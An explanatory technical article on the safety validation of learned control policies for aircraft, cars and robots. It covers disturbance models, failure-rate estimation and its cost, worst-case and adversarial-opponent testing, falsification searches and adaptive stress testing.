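# Safety validation of learned control policies: finding the disturbances that cause failure and estimating how often it happens

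## What is being tested, and why is ordinary testing too slow?

Safety validation is the testing of an automated system, usually in simulation, to find out what makes it fail and how often it will fail in use. Engineers apply it to aircraft collision-avoidance systems, self-driving cars, ships and robots. Many of these now run on a learned control policy, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the system observes into its next action. Engineers can't check the policy by reading it because nobody wrote it line by line, but they can run the system many times under varied conditions and look at what happens. A good policy rarely fails, so this takes an enormous number of runs, and much of the field's work is aimed at reducing that number.

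The common framework comes largely from one survey and one textbook. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) used a single statement of the problem to unite methods from optimisation, robot path planning, reinforcement learning and statistics. ("Cyber-physical" means software that acts on the physical world.) The textbook is *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), by Mykel Kochenderfer, who also co-wrote the survey, and others. Penguin Random House describes it as starting from a common formulation, then covering methods that sample failures, and then mathematical proof. Aircraft collision avoidance is a common example, and a 2025 talk at JuliaCon, a programming conference, used it to demonstrate the book's methods.

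### The parts of a test

For an aircraft whose learned policy has to keep it clear of other traffic, the system under test is the policy together with the aircraft, sensors and software it works with. Testing the network alone would miss many flaws. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built a simulator for whole self-driving systems, partly because flaws often arise at the interfaces between components.

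A disturbance, written x, is anything random that the system does not choose. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the field gives sensor noise, the behaviour of others and the weather as examples. A random starting position also counts. For a whole run, x is the sequence of disturbances. If one gust and one sensor error enter every second for fifty seconds, x has a hundred numbers.

The disturbance model, p(x), is a probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance is in real operation. Experts can specify it from their own knowledge, or engineers can fit it to data. For highway driving, O'Kelly and colleagues fit a model to data by training imitations of human drivers on traffic recordings from the US Department of Transportation. Any failure rate is calculated under such a model, so its accuracy depends on how well the model matches real operation.

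The safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen. For two aircraft, Corso and colleagues require that the horizontal separation never be under 500 feet while the vertical separation is under 100 feet. A run that breaks the property is a failure. The property depends on where both aircraft are, which is one reason engineers have to test the system and its surroundings together.

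Knowing only whether each run was safe or failed gives little help in finding failures. If two aircraft pass 600 feet apart and another two pass five miles apart, both pairs have flown safely, but the first came much closer to failure. Engineers therefore also compute a safety margin, which measures how far a run stayed from failure and is zero or less when the run fails. For aircraft, the margin is usually based on the distance at closest approach. O'Kelly and colleagues used the shortest time to collision during the run.

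Most of the methods treat the system as a black box, which means they run it and observe the outcome without using its inner workings. Sometimes those workings are too complex to reason about or are a trade secret, as Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) point out for ships, whose subsystems may come from several suppliers, in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. A black-box method needs little more than a simulator, so it can test both a hand-written controller and a network with a billion weights.

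### Why not prove that the system is safe?

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no disturbance in a stated set can cause a failure. Such a proof gives stronger assurance than any number of test runs. Corso and colleagues treat formal verification as separate from safety validation. For learned policies, the usual obstacle is size, and they wrote that networks with millions of weights are generally too large to verify this way.

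That judgement is now somewhat out of date. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the control networks among them are far smaller, with about 13,000 parameters for aircraft collision avoidance and 275 for a stability problem with a small quadrotor model. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

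A policy in use is also harder to verify than a network on its own. A typical competition entry concerns a network's output for a given range of inputs, whereas a policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next. A verifier has to follow the whole loop, and its bounds loosen as it goes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) treats the network and vehicle together. In its benchmarks, most of the looseness came from the equations of motion rather than the networks, which were small (one had 500 neurons). The image-based experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

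For many systems, the claim to be proved is also false, a problem that faster computers would not solve. Any driving policy can end up in a crash that another driver causes. O'Kelly and colleagues add that "correct" driving is hard to define, giving the example of a car that runs a red light, harming nobody, to escape an out-of-control truck coming up from behind. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) observe that on city streets it is trivial to show that failures exist, and that their frequency matters more. A proof is better for a small component with a precise specification, but a failure rate is usually more informative for a whole vehicle in traffic.

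### Three tasks and one distribution

Write m(x) for the safety margin of the run that disturbance x produces. Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks, and the easiest to state is falsification, which means finding any disturbance that makes the system fail:

find x such that m(x) ≤ 0

One such x shows that the system can fail, and engineers can replay it to see what went wrong. But it may be a combination of gusts and errors so rare that no aircraft will meet it in a century. It may also be only one of many that cause failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the space of failures.

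To keep freaks from crowding out realistic cases, engineers can look for the most likely failure, the failing disturbance with the highest density under the disturbance model:

maximise p(x) subject to m(x) ≤ 0

The most likely failure is a sensible place to start repairs, but it may represent only a small share of the total probability of failure. A broad region of moderately likely failures can account for more accidents than a narrow region that contains the most likely one.

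For certification the relevant quantity is the failure rate, also called the failure probability. It is the probability that a run fails when x comes from the disturbance model:

p = E[1{m(x) ≤ 0}] = ∫ 1{m(x) ≤ 0} p(x) dx

The symbol 1{…} equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of all disturbances that cause failure. A plain p is the failure rate, a single number, and p(x) is the disturbance model. Sitorus and colleagues adopt the same three tasks for ship collision avoidance in a November 2026 paper, so the scheme is now also used outside aviation and driving.

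All three tasks are questions about one object, the failure distribution. This is the disturbance model restricted to the disturbances that cause failure and rescaled so that its total is one:

p(x | failure) = 1{m(x) ≤ 0} p(x) / p

Any sample from the failure distribution is a counterexample, its highest point is the most likely failure, and its normalizing constant is the failure rate. Sampling from it freely would also reveal every failure mode, meaning every group of similar failures, in its true proportion. But nobody knows this distribution in advance. As Corso and colleagues note, the margin comes from a black box, and the p in the denominator is the failure rate that engineers are trying to estimate.

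### An example small enough to check by hand

Suppose that only two random things happen in an encounter between two aircraft. The first, x₁, is the other aircraft's departure from its expected path, positive if it climbs and negative if it descends. The second, x₂, is the error in the sensor's distance reading, positive if the other aircraft seems farther away than it is. Both are independent standard normal variables, so each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the disturbance model is

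p(x) = (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2)

The system fails when |x₁| and x₂ are both at least 3, meaning that the other aircraft climbs or descends unusually hard while the sensor badly overestimates the distance. A suitable safety margin is m(x) = 3 − min(|x₁|, x₂), which is zero or negative exactly when both conditions hold. Climbing and descending are separate failure modes, with a wide safe region between them.

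A standard normal variable lands outside ±3 with probability 0.0027 and above +3 with probability 0.00135. The disturbances are independent, so the failure rate is the product of these two probabilities, about 3.6 in a million.

Falsification succeeds here if it finds, for instance, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 5, even though the density of that failure is about 100,000 times lower than that of the most likely failure. Two points, (3, 3) and (−3, 3), tie for most likely. Each lies in a separate mode containing half of the failure probability, so a search that stops at either point misses half of all failures. Within each mode, most of the probability lies close to the corner, and the average failure in the climbing mode is at about (3.28, 3.28). Formal verification would correctly return "unsafe", since a normal variable can take any value, but it would return the same verdict whether failures came once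 in a thousand runs or once in a trillion.

### Counting failures

In this example, a short multiplication gives the failure rate. With a real policy, nobody knows the shape of the failure region, so the obvious approach is to count failures. In plain Monte Carlo, we draw N disturbances from the disturbance model, run the system on each, and divide the number of failures by N.

On average, the plain Monte Carlo estimate equals the true failure rate, and engineers can spread the runs over as many computers as they have. The method is as accurate with a hundred disturbances per run as with two, if the failure rate is the same. A grid with ten values for each of a hundred disturbances would have 10¹⁰⁰ points.

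Its weakness shows in the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value. Each run is a yes-or-no event that comes out "failed" with probability p, and such an event has variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives

relative error = √((1 − p) / (pN))

The runs must be independent. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) also assumes this for a learned landing controller, but says this assumption must be modified if earlier results influence the choice of later tests.

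When the failure probability p is small, 1 − p is close to one, so the relative error is about 1/√(pN). Since pN is the expected number of failures in N runs, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 27 million runs at a failure rate of 3.6 in a million.

| Runs | Failures to expect | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
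|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 520% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 69% | 170% |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 3% | 52% |
| 10 million | 36 | practically zero | 17% |
| 27 million | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

The upper rows are the worrying ones because a team that runs 100,000 simulated encounters will more often than not see no failure. A run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't show what a failure would look like.

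Recent papers report similar numbers. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 in ten thousand for a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. Failures in the two-aircraft example are a hundred times rarer. *SCARCE* (2026), which deals with rare errors of image classifiers and language models, reports that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with 10% relative error takes ten million runs, which matches the formula.

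Whether 27 million runs is too many depends on how long each run takes. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full simulation of a drone mission took over 24 seconds. At that speed, 27 million runs would take one computer about 21 years, or a thousand computers about a week. A simplified stand-in for the simulator, built around a single safety property, finished in under half a second, which would cut the time on one computer to about five months. A large company could afford a week on a thousand computers once, but it would have to repeat the runs after every change to the policy and for each new disturbance model.

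### Better policies need longer tests

The better a system performs, the harder it becomes to estimate its failure rate with confidence, which Sinha and colleagues single out as a major challenge. The number of runs needed for a fixed relative error is inversely proportional to the failure probability p, so a policy that fails half as often needs twice as many runs.

The number of runs grows more steeply with the size of the disturbances that a policy can withstand. If the aircraft in the example failed when |x₁| and x₂ both reached 2 instead of 3, estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% would take about 97,000 runs. With the limit at 3 it takes 27 million, and if retraining pushed the limit to 4, it would take 50 billion. That last increase of one standard deviation makes the test some 1,800 times longer because the normal distribution has thin tails. More generally,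 according to O'Kelly and colleagues, when the safety measure has light tails, the number of runs grows exponentially as the failure threshold moves outward.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers a car maker that can accept at most one at-fault accident in 100 million miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car meets this standard. By the formula above, it would have to drive about 10 billion to measure a rate of that size to within 10%. Rare failures can also make testing slow in simulation, where the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the whole safety problem of self-driving cars to this rarity combined with the huge number of ways traffic can vary.

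Comparing two versions of a policy is even more demanding. Suppose a new version of the aircraft policy fails 20% less often than the old one, and engineers run each version 27 million times. The true difference between the failure rates is only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the measured difference, so the test could easily miss the improvement or, less often, rank the new version as worse. Nearly all of the computing goes into runs that end safely. Only about 100 of the old version's 27 million encounters end in failure, and engineers have only those 100 to study when they try to find out what went wrong.

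## How does this differ from worst-case attacks and from adversarial testing without probabilities?

A team that can't run 27 million encounters might try to cause failures instead of waiting for them. Researchers have done this to learned policies for years, mostly without a disturbance model. Some alter the policy's observations by up to a fixed amount and search for the alteration that does the most harm. Others train an opponent to beat the policy in simulation. Both approaches find failures quickly, but neither measures how often failures occur in ordinary use. The policy that looks better under one kind of test can also look worse under another.

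| | Worst-case attack | Adversarial testing without probabilities | Validation under a disturbance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester may change | Observations or actions, within a fixed budget | Another agent's behaviour or the whole scenario, within rules the tester sets | Any disturbance the model covers |
| What the tester optimises | The policy's reward, downwards | The opponent's wins, or collisions | The probability of the failure found, or the accuracy of the estimated failure rate |
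| What the result means | The reward can fall at least this low within the budget | This opponent can beat this policy | Failures occur at about this rate, if the model is right |

### Attacks within a budget

An attack on observations leaves the world itself alone. The other aircraft is where it is, but the policy receives a false reading and acts on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put this into mathematical form as a "state-adversarial" decision process. In each true state s, an adversary ν shows the policy another state, ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives. The worst case is the lowest expected reward that any such adversary can bring about:

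minimise over ν: E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with ν(s) in B(s) for every s

The r's are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the action takes effect in the true state, s. In the experiments with simulated robots, B(s) contained every state in which no reading differed from the truth by more than ε, the budget. The formula doesn't include the probability of a false reading, so the adversary can use any reading within the budget without penalty, but none outside it.

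The first such attacks on trained policies were on video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took policies for four Atari games, trained with three algorithms, and altered the screen images before the policies received them. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from zero to one, cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when a computer stores the image with the usual 256 levels of brightness, so an ordinary camera could not produce it. The result shows a weakness in the networks, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would fail by accident.

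Zhang and colleagues compared random errors in a policy's observations with errors chosen by an attacker within the same limits. A standard policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, earned a reward of about 4,620 in normal conditions. Random errors reduced this by 3%, to about 4,480, while the strongest attack reduced it by 80%, to 914.

Two of the other attacks on that policy barely lowered its reward, leaving it at about 4,590 and 4,470. A team that had tried only those two would have called the policy robust. An attack can show that the reward falls at least a certain amount, but a stronger attack may lower it further. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a simulated racing car that has to reach a goal. A simple attack lowered the car's average reward from 26.0 to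 23.1, and the paper's own attack lowered it to 20.0 within the same budget. Work such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead tries to prove a lower bound on reward that holds against any attack.

Attack results are also easy to misread. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of trained agent, attack and defence. One lunar-lander agent kept only 59% of its normal score under attack, while a highway-driving agent trained with the same algorithm lost nothing. A defence that replaces suspicious readings did far more damage to the driving agent than the attacks did, cutting its score to about a sixth of normal. Another lunar-lander agent scored well above normal when attacked. Mohan and colleagues don't count this as robustness, because the agent performed poorly even without attacks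 and the false readings sometimes helped it.

The size of the disturbance budget matters at least as much as the choice of attack. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) point out that an adversary without a limit can raise the cost indefinitely by making the disturbances larger. They divide the total cost by the total squared size of the disturbances instead of fixing a budget, so larger disturbances help the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster than their squared size. The idea comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that bounds how much a system can amplify disturbances, but Lee and Lee claim no formal guarantee for their version.

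Even when a fixed budget keeps each disturbance plausible, a long run of them can be practically impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations compound from step to step, and that overly aggressive ones can make the task unsolvable. Suppose a run has a hundred independent, normally distributed gusts, and the adversary can set each to at most 3.5 standard deviations. A gust at least that strong in a given direction is unusual but believable, with a probability of about one in 4,300. The worst case may well be a hundred of them in a row, all in that direction, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁶³.

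### Opponents with no likelihood attached

Most people who might cause trouble for a car can only act in front of it. Someone who can rewrite its sensor readings has probably already broken into it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) started from this limit in *Adversarial Policies*, noting that a pedestrian can change the camera image by moving but can't make a building disappear. They trained opponents that act in the same simulated world as the policy under test and have no access to its inputs or weights.

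In one game, a humanoid robot tries to run past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the trained adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over even though it could have gone past. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning by changing what the runner observed. Strange behavior alone doesn't explain the adversary's success, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

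The mathematics is simple because the tested policy stays fixed. Its reactions become part of the opponent's surroundings, and the opponent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

maximise over opponent policies: E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R is the opponent's reward, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The objective does not include the disturbance model p(x), so the opponent may do anything that its body and the rules permit, without being penalized for improbable moves.

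Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used the same approach in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* to train opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences and found that none withstood newly trained opponents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended the attack to a third party that isn't the victim's direct opponent. In a simulated highway task, that agent reduced the victims' success rate from 100% to 12%.

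For control policies, the clearest demonstration is in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, by Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020). They tested two networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, that follow another car on a motorway and try to stay two seconds behind it. Neither crashed in ten hours of ordinary simulated testing, and Kuutti and colleagues remark that the imitation policy looked safer. Its smallest gap was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the reinforcement learning policy.

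Then they trained the car in front to cause collisions. It could brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, within set speed ranges. In 50,000 five-minute episodes against each policy, it caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation policy and 16 with the other. The collisions also exposed the flaw in the imitation policy, which kept accelerating to close any gap longer than two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking hard.

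This finding is very useful, but 11,227 collisions in 50,000 episodes shouldn't be read as a crash rate of 22%, because the count depends on how quickly the opponent learned and how long the researchers let it train. In the narrowest speed range, the opponent needed 563 episodes on average to cause its first collision. Kuutti and colleagues kept the lead car's driving plausible by limiting its speed and acceleration, but those limits don't show how often real drivers behave this way.

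The driving literature adds to the confusion by using "collision rate" to mean how often the adversary succeeds. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) defines it as the probability of a collision between the target and the adversarial vehicle. In *SaFeR* (2026), a program that generates dangerous traffic scenes, the target car replays a recorded drive and doesn't react while the rate is measured. A high rate there means the generator works well, but it doesn't measure the safety of any driving policy, because no policy controls the target car. *SaFeR* does check realism by comparing the adversary's speeds and accelerations with those in recorded traffic. That rules out impossible driving, but a car can keep to ordinary speeds and still make a series of moves that almost no driver would make. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and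 Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), calls the balance between exposing failures and staying plausible the central challenge of the work.

Tests of this kind are sometimes called "distribution-free" because they use no probability distribution. In statistics, however, the term describes a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution is. For example, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of failures in N independent runs is likely to be from the true failure rate, without assuming anything about the shape of p(x). But the runs still have to come from p(x), and 11,227 collisions with a trained opponent don't meet that condition.

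### Two policies that swap places

The two-aircraft example shows how much the answers can differ. The policy in that example, policy A, fails when |x₁| and x₂ both reach 3. Policy B controls the same aircraft under the same disturbances, but fails only if x₁ is within 0.0001 of 3 and x₂ is within 0.0001 of zero.

B's failure region is a square with sides of 0.0002, so its area is 4 × 10⁻⁸. The density of the disturbance model there is (1/2π) exp(−4.5), or about 0.0018. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of about 7 in 100 billion.

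| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from (0, 0) to the nearest failure | 4.24 | 3.00 |
| Fails under an attack with budget 3.5 | No | Yes |
| Density of the most likely failure | 0.00002 | 0.0018 |
| Failure rate | 3.6 in a million | 7 in 100 billion |
| Encounters per failure, on average | 270,000 | 14 billion |

An attack that can choose any disturbance within a straight-line distance of 3.5 from the origin breaks B but cannot break A. In operation, however, A fails about 50,000 times as often as B. Comparing A and B by their most likely failures also wrongly ranks A as safer. Under this disturbance model, the density depends only on distance from the origin, so the nearest failure is also the most likely one.

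The budget also excludes about one encounter in 460, those with a disturbance farther than 3.5 from the origin. These encounters are 600 times as common as A's failures, and they include all of A's failures. The result also depends on how distance is measured. If the budget limits each coordinate separately, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, A's nearest failure is at 3 and B's is at 2.9999, so the test can hardly distinguish the two policies.

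Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares the difference to that between the tallest peak and the widest. If the height of a landscape represents the harm done by each disturbance, a worst-case search looks for the highest point, however narrow, whereas the probability of failure depends on how much ground the peaks cover. Width also matters to an attacker whose aim is imperfect. An opponent who can choose both disturbances, but with a random error of 0.01 in each, would succeed about 6 times in 100,000 attempts when aiming at B's defect. With a budget of 4.5, the same opponent could aim well inside A's failure region, at (3.1, 3.1), and succeed practically every time.

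B is an extreme, invented example, but rankings also reverse in published experiments. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared standard training with training against the strongest adversary, which produces a "robust" policy, on four simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the standard policy earned a reward of 5,048 in normal conditions and 4,463 with random errors in its observations, while the robust policy earned 1,412 and 1,363. Under the worst attack, the standard policy dropped to −213, while the robust one still earned 1,079. The order reversed in the same way on all four robots. These are rewards, not failure rates, so the parallel with A and B is loose, but a team choosing between the policies would face the same dilemma.

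Good normal performance and robustness to the worst case don't always conflict. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to keep its actions steady when its observations changed slightly. It earned a reward of 6,624 normally and 6,074 under the strongest attack, compared with 5,271 and 884 for a standard policy. Li and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to training against the strongest adversary, which creates many mediocre solutions where learning gets stuck.

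A policy can pass the hardest scenario and still fail an easier one, so engineers can't rely on testing only the hardest. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that passing a harder scenario generally doesn't mean an existing autopilot will pass easier ones. B fails at (3, 0), where the sensor is perfect, but passes at (3, 3), where the other aircraft climbs just as hard and the sensor is badly wrong.

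### Which test for which danger

Estimating a failure rate requires assuming that the disturbances don't depend on the policy. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) sort the variables in a system's surroundings by whether this assumption is reasonable. The weather doesn't depend on a self-driving car's policy, and engineers can model most other traffic from recordings. But a person trying to defeat the car's safety measures will change tactics whenever the policy changes. For such variables, He and colleagues recommend assuming the worst within reasonable limits, such as those set by law and expert knowledge.

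For example, KataGo's results against normal opponents gave no sign that it would lose 97% of its games to an opponent that plays Go badly. Human experts have since learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. Policy B would be similarly vulnerable if someone found its defect and could trigger it precisely. Its failure rate of 7 in 100 billion is for accidents and would not hold against someone who can repeat the failure on purpose. Policy A is the better choice against such an opponent, as long as the opponent's budget does not exceed 3.5.

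Worst-case tests also make sense when there are no trustworthy probabilities, for instance with a new sensor that has no operating history. If the standard deviation of A's sensor errors turned out to be 1.5 instead of 1, A would fail 17 times as often as calculated, but the smallest disturbance that breaks it would be the same. As a compromise between the two approaches, engineers can calculate the highest failure rate over a set of plausible disturbance models.

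But the choice of budget needs justifying as much as a probability does. With a large enough budget, every driving policy fails, and the test no longer distinguishes a good one from a bad one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against the worst case as overly conservative and training for the average case as brittle, and proposes requiring robustness to most disturbances instead of all. Zhao connects worst-case robustness with security and the probability of failure with safety, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. That division seems broadly right for vehicles and robots in environments where nobody is trying to make them fail.

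Acceptable failure rates already exist in some fields. He et al. cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. An engineer can compare an estimated rate with such thresholds, or use it to decide whether a better sensor would prevent more accidents than a better policy. The distance to the nearest failure doesn't allow either comparison, because nobody can convert it into a number of accidents.

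A tester can also search for failures as an adversary would and still account for how likely each condition is. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict a policy's failures from the failures of its earlier, weaker versions, and used it to pick difficult starting conditions. In the median case, their search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure of a simulated car, and 3,100 times fewer for a humanoid. Because they knew how likely each starting condition was in normal operation, they could correct for having chosen difficult ones and get an estimate of the failure rate that is right on average.

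## How are disturbances that cause failure found?

The simplest search for a failure ignores how likely each disturbance is and tries to make the safety margin as small as possible. This is falsification written as an optimisation problem:

minimise m(x) over all x, stopping as soon as m(x) ≤ 0

Plain Monte Carlo draws each run independently, so even after 100,000 safe encounters it doesn't use their results to choose what to try next. A search that uses the margin can pick out the encounter that came closest to failure and try variations of it. This requires a margin that summarises a whole run in one number, even when the safety property combines several conditions.

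### From a safety rule to a number

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Corso and colleagues use it to write their separation rule for two aircraft:

□[0,∞) ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. The box means "always", and the brackets after it give the period, here the whole run. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Engineers can also use ◇, which means "eventually", to require that a vehicle come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

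The formula also gives a number, called its robustness, by a few fixed substitutions. A comparison such as d_h < 500 becomes the amount by which it holds, 500 − d_h. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "not" reverses the sign, and "always" takes the smallest value over time. Working outwards from the innermost bracket gives

robustness = smallest value over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

Four moments from an invented encounter show how this works:

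| Time | Horizontal separation | Vertical separation | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 2,000 ft | 60 ft | 1,500 | −40 | 1,500 |
| 30 s | 700 ft | 130 ft | 200 | 30 | 200 |
| 35 s | 450 ft | 140 ft | −50 | 40 | 40 |
| 45 s | 1,500 ft | 90 ft | 1,000 | −10 | 1,000 |

The run's safety margin is 40 feet, the smallest number in the last column. At 35 seconds the aircraft were too close horizontally, and only their vertical separation kept the run safe. If the vertical separation had been 85 feet at that moment, the margin would have been −15 feet and the run would have been a failure. Applying the same substitutions to the rule that |x₁| and x₂ must not both reach 3 gives the margin in the two-aircraft example, 3 − min(|x₁|, x₂).

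Robustness can mislead a search when it treats variables with different scales alike. Suppose a failure occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft that pass 600 feet apart at the same altitude have a margin of 100 feet, and so do two that pass one directly above the other with 200 feet between them. The first pair is much closer to failing, since an airliner covers 100 feet horizontally in a fraction of a second. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.2 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Corso and colleagues note that such rescaling requires knowing the range of each variable, which engineers may not know in advance.

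Robustness also has kinks where the minimum or maximum of two values switches from one to the other. In the two-aircraft example, the margin at (1, 1) is 2. Raising either x₁ or x₂ alone to 2 leaves the margin at 2. A search that changes one disturbance at a time and keeps only improvements would never leave this point, although changing both together leads directly to a failure.

### Three ways to search

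Black-box optimisation treats the whole run as a function that takes a sequence of disturbances and returns a margin. Simulated annealing, one of the oldest methods, makes a random change to the current sequence and reruns the simulation. It always keeps a change that lowers the margin, and keeps one that raises it with probability exp(−β × increase). If β is 2, a change that raises the margin by 0.5 has a 37% chance of being kept. Keeping some of these changes lets the search escape local minima. Evolutionary algorithms instead combine and mutate a population of sequences. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the margins found so far and uses it to choose the next run. This helps when each run takes a lot of computation, but the usual models work poorly with many disturbances or many runs.

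These optimisers only need a simulator that accepts a sequence and returns a margin, but they are less effective when sequences are long. With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences, and the optimiser has no information indicating that the first 20 steps of a near-collision might be worth keeping while it varies the rest.

Tree search through states, borrowed from robot path planning, does reuse those first 20 steps. The best-known version, the rapidly exploring random tree, starts from the initial state and repeats four steps:

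1. Pick a random target state, such as a particular position and speed for each aircraft.
2. Find the state already in the tree that is nearest to the target.
3. Choose a disturbance that should move the system from there towards the target.
4. Simulate one step and add the resulting state to the tree.

The tree spreads through the states the system can reach until a branch enters the failure region. The method requires a simulator that exposes its state and can either restart from a stored state or replay a branch exactly. It also needs a measure of distance between states, which is hard to define when states combine different units, such as feet of altitude and degrees of heading. If the system can reach only a small part of the state space, most targets are unreachable and the tree grows slowly. Corso and colleagues describe a version that grows backwards in time from a failure. It did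 better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state.

Reinforcement learning trains a tester to follow a rule that chooses each disturbance based on the current state, as Kuutti and colleagues did with the car in front. The tester can therefore react to randomness it doesn't control, and long runs are less of a problem. Many of these algorithms need only a simulator that can reset and step forward, but they may need a very large number of runs, and their training can fail for reasons unrelated to the system under test.

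| Method | What the simulator must provide | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | A margin for each complete sequence of disturbances | Long runs, because the number of possible sequences explodes |
| Tree search through states | Its state, and exact restarts or replays | No sensible distance between states; few reachable states; uncontrolled randomness |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually an observation after every step | Many runs needed; unstable training |

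None of these methods necessarily favours likely failures over unlikely ones. Las Vegas tree search, another method that Corso and colleagues cover, favours extreme disturbances on the assumption that they are more likely to break the system. This is a reasonable way to find a first counterexample quickly, but it is poorly suited to finding likely failures.

### Rewarding likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure by putting the disturbance model into the tester's reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the method in full. The tester is a reinforcement learner whose actions are the disturbances. In state sₜ it chooses xₜ, the system under test responds, and the tester receives a reward:

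- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the run ends
- −d if the run ends without a failure
- R if the run ends in failure

The first term is the logarithm of the disturbance's density under the disturbance model, given the current state. The miss distance, d, measures how close the run came to failure. R is a constant, zero or more, that is the same for every failure. With R at zero, the tester gets nothing further for a failure and merely avoids the penalty. (The survey by Corso and colleagues prints these terms as a cost to be minimised, but with the log-probability still positive. Followed literally, that would reward the tester for unlikely disturbances. The signs here are those of the 2020 paper.)

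Since a logarithm turns products into sums, the rewards collected along the way add up to the log-density of the whole sequence:

Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) = log Π p(xₜ | sₜ)

This holds when the disturbances at different steps are independent given the state. All steps count equally, without reinforcement learning's usual discount for later rewards. Every failure receives the same R, so one failure has a higher total reward than another exactly when its sequence of disturbances has a higher probability density.

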